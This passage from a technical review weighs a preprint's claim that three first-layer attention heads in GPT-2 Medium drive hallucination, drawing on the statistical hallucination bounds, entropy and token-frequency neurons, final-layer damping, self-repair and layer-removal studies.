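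Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to prompts and to "I don't know" as a valid answer. They did this by relating the generation of text to a yes-or-no question, which is whether a given text is valid. Without prompts, let $V$ be the set of valid texts, $E$ the set of erroneous ones, $p$ the training distribution and $\hat p$ the model. The model can act as a classifier that accepts a text if $\hat p$ is above $1/|E|$. Let $A$ be the set of texts it accepts, and let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be its error rate on an even mixture of samples from $p$ and random errors. Then the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

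$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

The reasoning is short. Twice the classifier's error rate is the share of real texts it rejects plus the share of $E$ it accepts:

$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = p(\text{not } A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the last term is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The other term differs from $\hat p(\text{not } A)$ by at most $\delta$. $\hat p(\text{not } A)$ is the total probability of the rejected errors and the rejected valid texts, and each rejected valid text has probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they contribute at most $|V|/|E|$. Combining these inequalities and rearranging gives the bound.

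The term $\delta$ measures calibration at a single threshold, so a small $\delta$ is a weaker requirement than a low ECE. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should make $\delta$ small. It equals the slope of the training loss when the model scales all probabilities above the threshold by a common factor. If the slope weren't zero, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, and training would tend to find that rescaling.

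For arbitrary facts with prompts, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, and $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$. The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by $N$. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates. If $\mathrm{sr}$ is 20%, $N$ is 100 million and $\delta$ is zero, the model must give a wrong date at least 18.0% of the time. With a million examples, this guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, and a large enough $\delta$ reduces it to zero.

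### Do the theorem's authors think hallucination is inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues call it inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but have not had the later training that shapes their answers. Their counterexample is a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of its training text. GPT-2 Medium is a base model, so the result could apply to it, but only for the kinds of facts that meet the result's assumptions.

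Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. "Paris is the capital of France" appears many times in any large collection of web text. If the preprint's factual probe consists of well-known facts like this, their theorem doesn't explain the model's errors on that probe.

The theorem also can't identify a circuit. The proof uses only a model's output probabilities, so two models with identical outputs have the same bound even if one of them has no attention heads. Kalai and colleagues point out that their analysis doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. It doesn't involve a component that recognises truth either. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the original framework counts a statement as a fact if the document distribution can produce it. By this definition,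 a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

The theorem also treats declining to answer as a way to avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through later training because most tests give "I don't know" no credit, which rewards guessing. More hedging of this kind would reduce false statements. A flatter distribution can increase them, because a model that samples from it will name the wrong city more often. The preprint's claim that hedging heads underlie hallucination therefore makes sense only if hedging means flattening the distribution.

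### Calibration improves without the heads

The preprint reports that removing the three heads improves GPT-2 Medium's calibration, the opposite of what we would expect if they kept the model calibrated. L10H7 in GPT-2 small is a better candidate for that role, since McDougall and colleagues report that its suppression of copying improves the model's calibration.

The preprint's result doesn't contradict the theorem. ECE on a set of short prompts is a different quantity from $\delta$, and a model that makes more errors than the minimum can reduce both its errors and its miscalibration. But a circuit that enforced the theorem's trade-off should improve calibration and reduce accuracy, whereas these heads make both worse, according to the preprint's figures.

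The author's interpretation could still hold if the heads improve calibration on ordinary text and harm it only on short prompts. Measuring ECE on web text with and without the heads would test this. Loss on web text would be less informative. It would probably rise without the heads, because training could have shrunk them if they were harmful, but removing almost any useful head would also raise it.

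### Entropy neurons

The best-documented components that do regulate confidence are in the last layer. They include entropy neurons, which lower confidence through the final LayerNorm and which Baroni and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Medium. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2 small's last MLP by searching for neurons that have large output weights but change every token's logit by nearly the same amount. Training penalises large weights, so such neurons probably do something useful.

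About a dozen directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. The neurons write almost entirely along these directions, so they can increase LayerNorm's divisor without favouring any token. This known mechanism produces the opposite of the sharpness effect. If the divisor grows by 25%, logits of (3, 2, 1) become (2.4, 1.6, 0.8), and every logit difference shrinks by a fifth.

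To test whether entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 25,600 tokens of web text, once letting the LayerNorm divisor change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two versions had about the same effect on the loss. For the six entropy neurons they studied, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and sometimes most of it. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium and in models from four other families.

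Neuron 2,378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small has the clearest hedging role. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron activated and reduced the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues also tested the neuron on sequences of 100 tokens repeated once, which made the second half easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its first-half average, the entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%. This is strong evidence of hedging in the sense of flattening, because the experiment shows when and how the neuron acts and what happens when it is capped.

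The neuron's activity depends on earlier attention heads. It fell substantially when the researchers forced L5H1, a head that helps continue repeated text, to attend only to the first token. It fell further when they did the same to two similar heads in layers 5 and 6. An earlier head can therefore control confidence through neurons several layers later.

The heads in GPT-2 Medium's first layer could work the same way. One test would be to remove the three heads while holding the entropy neurons at their values from an ordinary run. If most of the fall in entropy disappeared, the heads would be acting through a general control of confidence. If it remained, the heads would be acting mainly through something other than these neurons.

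### Token-frequency neurons

A model can also hedge by moving its predictions towards the overall frequencies of tokens in the training data. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that predictions with higher entropy tend to be closer to these frequencies, with a correlation of −0.63 between entropy and distance from them. They also found last-layer neurons that change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

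One of these neurons, number 417, lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model tends to overpredict common tokens, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

Entropy neurons can't reverse a preference between two tokens, because they rescale every LD on a prompt by the same factor. Token-frequency neurons can reverse one, because the amount they add to LD depends on how frequent the two tokens are and not on the starting LD. If "Paris" is ten times as frequent as "Lyon" and a neuron adds 0.2 times each token's log frequency to its logit, LD rises by $0.2 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.46$. This increase is within the preprint's range and doesn't depend on which city is the capital. A per-prompt analysis of the three heads should therefore also include the difference in log frequency between the right answer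 and the alternative.

### Damping in the final layer

The clearest case of general hedging on factual answers in a GPT-2 model also occurs at the end of the network. Lv and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 225 prompts about capitals and decoded the residual stream after each layer. The probability of the right capital rose until layer 10, then dropped sharply in layer 11, the last one. The copy suppressors L10H7 and L11H10 weren't responsible, since they mainly suppressed the country's name.

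Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to two steps. Most heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the text, and some of them write vectors that promote frequent tokens such as "the" and "and". The last MLP then adds a vector that points towards the average of all tokens, weighted by how often each occurs. When Lv and colleagues stopped the heads from attending to the first token and subtracted the MLP's vector, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%, which multiplies its odds by about six.

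They found a similar vector in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. Within the plane defined by the capital's vector and the average token's vector, it points almost exactly from the capital towards the average, with a cosine similarity of 0.976. They call this account of the last MLP "anecdotal" because they could test it only in GPT-2 models. An unreviewed forum post, *Found consistent internal activation patterns preceding hallucinations in GPT-2*, describes similar suppression in the last layer.

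This damping mostly moves probability from capital cities to common words, so it may barely affect the choice between "Paris" and "Lyon". It makes right answers less likely and predictions less confident, and it doesn't require any component that recognises a fact. If removing the first-layer heads weakened the damping, that could explain the preprint's entropy result, and the logit difference would also rise wherever the alternative was a common word.

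### The prediction about human feedback

The author predicts that later training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or Constitutional AI would "intensify and reorient (rather than remove)" the suppressor heads. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and Constitutional AI uses a written set of principles to guide the feedback. No test of this prediction appears to have been published.

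The closest evidence comes from GPT-4's outputs. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's calibration curves for a multiple-choice test, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. Many different internal changes could have caused this decline, so it doesn't support the prediction about first-layer heads.

Mistral-7B would allow a direct test because it is available both as a base model and in a version trained to follow instructions, although such training doesn't necessarily include RLHF. A researcher could remove L0H22 and L0H23 from both versions and compare the changes in LD and entropy on the same prompts. The author would first have to define "reorient", since otherwise a weaker or opposite effect could also count as confirmation.

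## Why does disturbing the first layer affect everything after it?

The idea that early components constrain later ones can mean that later layers depend on the first layer's output and work badly without it, that they cannot undo what it writes, or that the first layer limits which answers the model can give. The preprint's early "attractor" would require more than dependence, but most published experiments test only dependence.

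Suppose the first layer writes a number $s = 1$, and a later layer sets the logit of "Paris" to $4s$. Setting $s$ to 0 lowers the logit from 4 to 0, so the later layer depends on $s$. Another component could keep the logit at 4 for any value of $s$ by adding $4(1-s)$. The drop to 0 shows that this model makes no such correction, but it doesn't show that the correction is impossible.

### Removing attention one layer at a time

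There is strong evidence that later layers depend on the first layer's attention. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) tested how much each layer's attention output matters in GPT-2, using four collections of English text. They measured the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes when the output changes slightly, and found that it was largest for the first layer's attention on every collection. When they removed the attention from one layer at a time, perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, rose far more for the first layer than for a later one. Both results held in versions of GPT-2 with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

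They give exact perplexities for three larger models:

| Model | Intact | Without the first layer's attention | Without one later layer's attention (average) | Rise in loss from removing the first (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.39 | 34.37 | 4.37 | 1.54 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 1.80 | 4.56 | 1.81 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B-Vision | 25.12 | 40.94 | 24.75 | 0.49 |

The 4.37 entry for LLaMA2-7B looks wrong. Taken literally, it means that removing the attention of a typical later layer greatly improves the model, which Kim and colleagues don't explain. They calculate that removing the first layer's attention is 7.9 times as bad as removing a later layer's, but that ratio depends on the odd figure. Removing the first layer's attention raises perplexity to 4.7 times that of the intact model.

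Deleting whole layers, including their MLPs, gives similar results. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely changed perplexity. The paper cites a similar result for ResNets, image-recognition networks that also add each layer's output to a running sum. Networks without such a sum are much less robust to losing a layer.

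Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages. In the first, they combine information from nearby tokens and turn raw token embeddings into vectors that reflect context. This would explain why the first layer is hard to replace, since without it later layers would receive raw embeddings, which they never do in normal use.

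Later layers can matter even though removing one has little effect. In CodeLLaMA-34B, removing one later layer's attention raises perplexity by 0.01 on average, but removing all attention raises it from 1.80 to 1,485. Several layers can do similar work, so the model still works when one is removed, but not when all are. The first layer may stand out partly because no other layer does the same job.

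These experiments also remove much more than the preprint's do. Zeroing three of the sixteen heads in GPT-2 Medium's first layer might do little damage, or even help on some prompts, although the layer's attention as a whole is essential.

### Why early gradients are large

A large gradient in the first layer is partly a result of its position. Let $g^m$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream after layer $m$, and let $J_m$ describe how layer $m$'s output responds to small changes in its input. Since each layer adds its output to the stream,

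$$g^{m-1} = g^m\,(I + J_m)$$

The identity matrix $I$ covers the route past the layer, and $J_m$ covers the route through it. The gradient at the first layer is multiplied by one factor of $I + J_m$ for every later layer. If each factor made the gradient 5% longer, the gradient after the first of 24 layers would be about three times as long as after the last ($1.05^{23} \approx 3.07$), even though no layer had a larger effect than any other.

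The length of the stream vector also matters. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) cites a finding that stream vectors grow exponentially in length from layer to layer. LayerNorm removes differences in length before each component reads the stream, so a change of length 1 has much more influence on what the next component reads if the stream has length 10 than if it has length 100.

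In LLaMA2-7B, the gradient at the first layer's attention was 506, 5.9 times the later layers' average of 86. That average doesn't show how uneven the later layers are. Their standard deviation was 102, and since gradient sizes can't be negative, a standard deviation above the average means that a few later layers had far larger gradients than most. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes, so the removal experiments are better evidence of how much the model depends on the first layer.

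### Breakage in early layers and self-repair in late ones

Whole layers may hide differences between heads. Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads in seven models: GPT-2 small, Medium and Large, Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, and Llama 7B. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on an unrelated text. They then compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect on that logit:

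$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and replacing the head's output removes this contribution. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up for the rest, a self-repair of 0.3. If it falls by 0.9, later components have lowered the logit by a further 0.4, so self-repair is −0.4. Rushing and Nanda call this negative self-repair breakage.

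For each head, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. For the two smaller GPT-2 models and the Pythia models, they selected these from a million tokens of the Pile. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though the amount varied widely between heads and tokens. They labeled the early part of their plot "Early-Layer Breakage".

We would expect this pattern if later layers use early heads' outputs as input. Removing a late head takes away one contribution to the answer, while removing an early one also disrupts the components that rely on it. But Rushing and Nanda say they did not focus on breakage, so they don't establish its cause. Their replacement also inserts information about a different text, which could disrupt later layers more than a missing signal would.

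The study includes GPT-2 Medium but doesn't test the preprint's claim about L0H2, L0H4 and L0H7, because it used the tokens for which a head's direct effect was most positive. A head that suppresses facts should matter most where that effect is negative.

### How normalisation can imitate repair

Some self-repair requires no response from later heads or MLPs at all. If removing a head shortens the final stream, the last LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. With a divisor of $S$ before the removal and $S'$ after it, and no other change downstream,

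$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing that head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

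The final LayerNorm's divisor depends on what replaces a head's output. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases with resampling, 98.75% with the head's mean output and 100% with zeros. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though that head's direct effect was positive, and the final LayerNorm was the only component that could change in response.

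Zeroing heads can therefore make them look like suppressors when they promote the right answer. This evidence comes from last-layer heads, and the size of the effect for a first-layer head is unknown. It is still a reason to repeat the preprint's ablation with the LayerNorm divisors held fixed, a control that Rushing and Nanda recommend. They also advise against zero ablation.

They describe a second mechanism in the MLPs. Some neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes, so removing the head also removes the cancellation. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but which ones varies between prompts. In Llama 7B, the last-layer neuron with the largest compensating effect made up for at least 10% of L30H8's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

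### Dependence develops during training

A transformer's design lets later layers depend on the first, but training determines how much they do. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) shows this in a four-layer model with four heads per layer and about 600,000 parameters. Each input is a six-character string with $K$ possible answers, followed by a two-character selector that determines which answer is right.

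A model that ignores the selector can at best guess evenly among the $K$ answers, which gives a loss of $\ln K$ (2.30 nats for 10 answers and 3.00 for 20). The model first learned to guess this way, stayed at that loss for thousands of steps and then quickly learned to use the selector. Sahasrabudhe zeroed each head at three points in training and measured how much the loss rose.

| Stage of training | Cost of zeroing one first-layer head, $K=10$ | Cost of zeroing one first-layer head, $K=20$ |
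|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the selector | Up to 0.02 | Up to 0.02 |
| The model is learning to use it | 1.27–1.41 | 1.03–1.72 |
| The model has learned to use it | 3.13–3.65 | 3.28–3.69 |

Before the change, removing any first-layer head barely affected the model's performance, but afterwards all four were essential. The architecture stayed the same, so the difference arose because the later layers had learned to rely on these heads.

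With one first-layer head zeroed, the trained model's loss is also higher than $\ln K$, the loss it would have if it ignored the selector and guessed evenly among the possible answers. The missing selector information alone can't explain this, so zeroing a head must also have made the model confident in wrong answers or disrupted how it read the string. Sahasrabudhe warns that zeros give later layers unfamiliar inputs, and suggests replacing a head's output with its mean as a fairer test. The task is also artificial, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about heads in GPT-2 Medium.

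A comparable change occurs in language models. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, calculated how much each head attends from one kind of token to another on average over a large body of text. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, they could replace every head with this average early in training without raising the loss. This stopped working around the time the models learned to continue repeated sequences. From then on, the replacement discarded information that the rest of the model had learned to use.

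### Which components read the first layer's output?

In GPT-2, the first component that can respond to a first-layer head is MLP0. If $x$ is the stream vector at the start of the layer and $a$ is the combined output of the layer's heads, the stream after the layer is

$$x + a + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x+a)\big)$$

In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel, so the MLP doesn't receive $a$:

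$$x + a + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\big)$$

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer of Pythia-70M, while in Gemma the MLP comes after attention. A first-layer head in Pythia can therefore influence other components only from the second layer (layer 1) onwards. Pythia also adds no position embeddings to the residual stream, so MLP0's output for "France" is the same in every text. In GPT-2, a first-layer head can act through MLP0 neurons that respond to the average of the surrounding words.

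Because of this difference, heads in Pythia's first layer couldn't lower the score of "Paris" by changing what MLP0 does, as three heads in GPT-2 Medium may have done. A similar result in Pythia would need a different explanation, such as an effect on heads in layer 1.

MLP0 has enough information to make a bigram prediction, which is a guess at the next token based only on the current one. After "is", for example, likely next tokens include "a", "the" and "not". *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searches trained transformers for a small set of parameters that is necessary and sufficient for such predictions, and finds that these parameters are important to the whole model's performance. Bigram predictions require no attention, so MLP0 can make them in both Pythia and GPT-2.

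Later layers then have to replace "a" or "the" with "Paris" where the context calls for it. A first-layer head that strengthened the bigram prediction would make "Paris" less likely without containing any information about capitals. This is easy to test, because the head should favour the same common words after "The capital of France is" and after "My favourite colour is".

To look for readers systematically, one can compare the directions in which a component writes with the directions that later components read. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, does this for every possible pair of components in seven models, including GPT-2 Medium. If $W$ is the matrix with which one component writes and $R$ the matrix with which another reads, the coupling coefficient is

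$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, which each read and write along a single direction, $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the directions are random, $C^2$ averages $1/d$ in a stream with $d$ dimensions. In GPT-2 Medium that is 1/1,024, or a $C$ of about 0.03.

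Depending on the model, 70% to 89% of head pairs had a level of alignment far from that expected by chance. Some were unusually well aligned, and others seemed less aligned than chance would predict. Strong connections often spanned many layers. The heads also formed groups, and removing one group that contained all five known induction heads reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%.

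Because of the long-range connections, the components most affected by a first-layer head may not be in the next layer. But a high $C$ shows only that the weights would allow two components to communicate, not that they do so on a given prompt. Richard Wang's method could list the components likely to read the output of L0H2, L0H4 and L0H7 in GPT-2 Medium, and path patching could then show which of those components matter for factual answers.

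### Cutting a connection versus training without it

Another part of *First Attentions Last* provides the best evidence that dependence isn't the same as a permanent limit. Kim and colleagues cut the connection between each layer's attention and the MLP in the same layer, but left the attention output in the stream for later layers. Perplexity rose from 7.39 to 892 in LLaMA2-7B and from 1.80 to 37 in CodeLLaMA-34B. Trained GPT-2 models also got worse without these connections.

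They then trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch with attention and MLPs in parallel, so it never had the connections. Its perplexity was 17.80, against 17.75 for the standard design. A model can therefore come to depend on a connection that it could have learned to do almost entirely without. Removing a first-layer head from a finished model likewise can't show whether the model could have learned to work without it, because the later layers get no chance to adapt.

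Kim and colleagues also trained models with new connections. In the design they call FAL, each MLP reads the first layer's attention output instead of the attention output from its own layer:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_i\big(\mathrm{LN}(X_i) + \mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{MHA}_1(\mathrm{LN}(X_1)))\big)$$

$X_i$ is the stream at the start of layer $i$, and $\mathrm{MHA}_1$ is the first layer's attention. FAL+ keeps the ordinary connections and adds the first layer's attention output to them.

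| Design | Perplexity, 774M parameters | Perplexity, 1.5B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 17.75 | 14.72 |
| Parallel attention and MLPs | 17.80 | Not reported |
| FAL | 17.55 | 14.23 |
| FAL+ | 17.24 | 14.12 |

The improvements are modest, about 0.03 nats for the smaller FAL+ model and 0.04 for the larger one. Kim and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. In a separate test on a 48-layer model, reusing the first layer's attention consistently worked better than reusing a later layer's. This makes it less likely that just any extra connection would have helped as much.

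They interpret the improvement as the result of counteracting dilution. The first layer's output stays in the stream, but it becomes a smaller part of the total as later layers add more. If the stream grows tenfold, a vector that once had a tenth of its length now has a hundredth. After training, the MLPs in the new designs gave the first layer's attention between 0.58 and 1 times the weight of their current input, so they made substantial use of the restored signal.

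This result fits poorly with the idea that an ordinary model can't overcome what its first layer writes. If the first layer's attention output already dominated the later layers, supplying it again should add little. The result suggests that the later layers would benefit from easier access to that output. However, it concerns the useful information in the output as a whole, so one harmful component could still persist.

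In one variant, the first MLP (MLP0) could read its own layer's attention output, while attention and the MLP ran in parallel in every later layer. This variant's perplexity was 17.98, slightly worse than the fully parallel model's 17.80. With only one run of each, the difference may be noise, but there is no sign that giving MLP0 the first attention output was enough to help. The benefit appeared when later MLPs received that output too.

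### Can later layers compensate?

Later layers in a transformer can cancel an early output, as heads in GELU-4L do with much of what L0H2 writes. Removing an early head leaves the token embeddings in the residual stream, so a later head can often use them to compute something similar.

At least one component of GPT-2 Medium, attention head L21H1, adjusts to what is already in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda added the head's output to the stream it reads and ran the head again. Its direct effect shrank, and it shrank further when they added three or five times the output.

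They suggest that many components may work this way, treating the stream as a provisional prediction and correcting the remaining error. If so, later layers should often compensate for a push against "Paris". But they also note anecdotal evidence against this hypothesis. Heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair, perhaps because the rest of the model always relies on their output. This is relevant because first-layer heads often join neighbouring tokens.

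A study of ambiguous words suggests that the amount of compensation may depend on the model. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They tested how well the distance between a model's two vectors for the shared word predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. Distances in the best layer explained 15% of the variation for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M.

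They then looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to "marinated" and whose attention to such cues grew as the model improved at the task during training. In Pythia-410M, the strongest relationships between attention and performance were generally in the first layer, though some later heads also showed them. Removing the selected heads made both models worse at distinguishing meanings, but the damage was clearer in Pythia-14M.

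The larger model may have more heads that can do the same work, including some in later layers, or the selected heads may have been less important to begin with. To distinguish these explanations, one could remove only the first-layer heads and repeat the comparison with human ratings after every layer. If a gap opened in the early layers and closed by the last, later layers would have restored the distinction. If the gap stayed open, they would not have compensated on this task, although they might learn to with further training.

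To apply the same approach to the preprint, a researcher could keep the three heads switched off, or fix their outputs at a constant value, and briefly retrain only the later layers. If factual accuracy and confidence then returned to the intact model's levels, the original change would reflect the inputs the later layers had adapted to. If they didn't return even after long training, that would be evidence of a more lasting limit.

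### Does the first layer limit the possible answers?

For a given prompt and fixed weights, the residual stream after any layer determines the final answer, so the first layer is not special in this respect.

A stricter claim would be that the first layer erases the difference between prompts that need different answers. If "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" produced exactly the same stream at every position, the later layers could not produce the correct answer to both. That would require the first layer's outputs to cancel the difference between the embeddings of "France" and "Italy" exactly. The first layer could make that difference harder for later layers to use, but the removal experiments don't test whether it does.

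The first layer also cannot permanently prevent the model from answering "Paris". A later component can add a vector that points towards "Paris" in the unembedding, and if any residual stream vector can make "Paris" the top answer, a large enough addition will do so. Whether such a stream vector exists depends on the unembedding and the final LayerNorm, not on the first layer. The later layers of a trained model may still not add a large enough vector.

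In another experiment, Adler and colleagues began with the token embeddings and repeatedly applied each head's average attention and the model's own MLPs. This closely reproduced how the average vector for each kind of token changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. The result is limited evidence that the starting point has a stronger role, because the average vector for "is" combines every context in which "is" occurs. Whether the next word should be "Paris" or "Rome" depends on how the vector in one particular text departs from that average.

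Judging by the preprint's numbers, the heads seem to shift the model's preferences rather than fix which answers are possible. If removing them raised the logit difference by 0.85, the top of the reported range, on every prompt, the model would switch from the wrong answer to the right one only where the difference started between −0.85 and 0. Showing that the heads make some answers unreachable would require finding right answers that never win while the heads are present, even on prompts that strongly favour those answers, but do win once the heads are removed.
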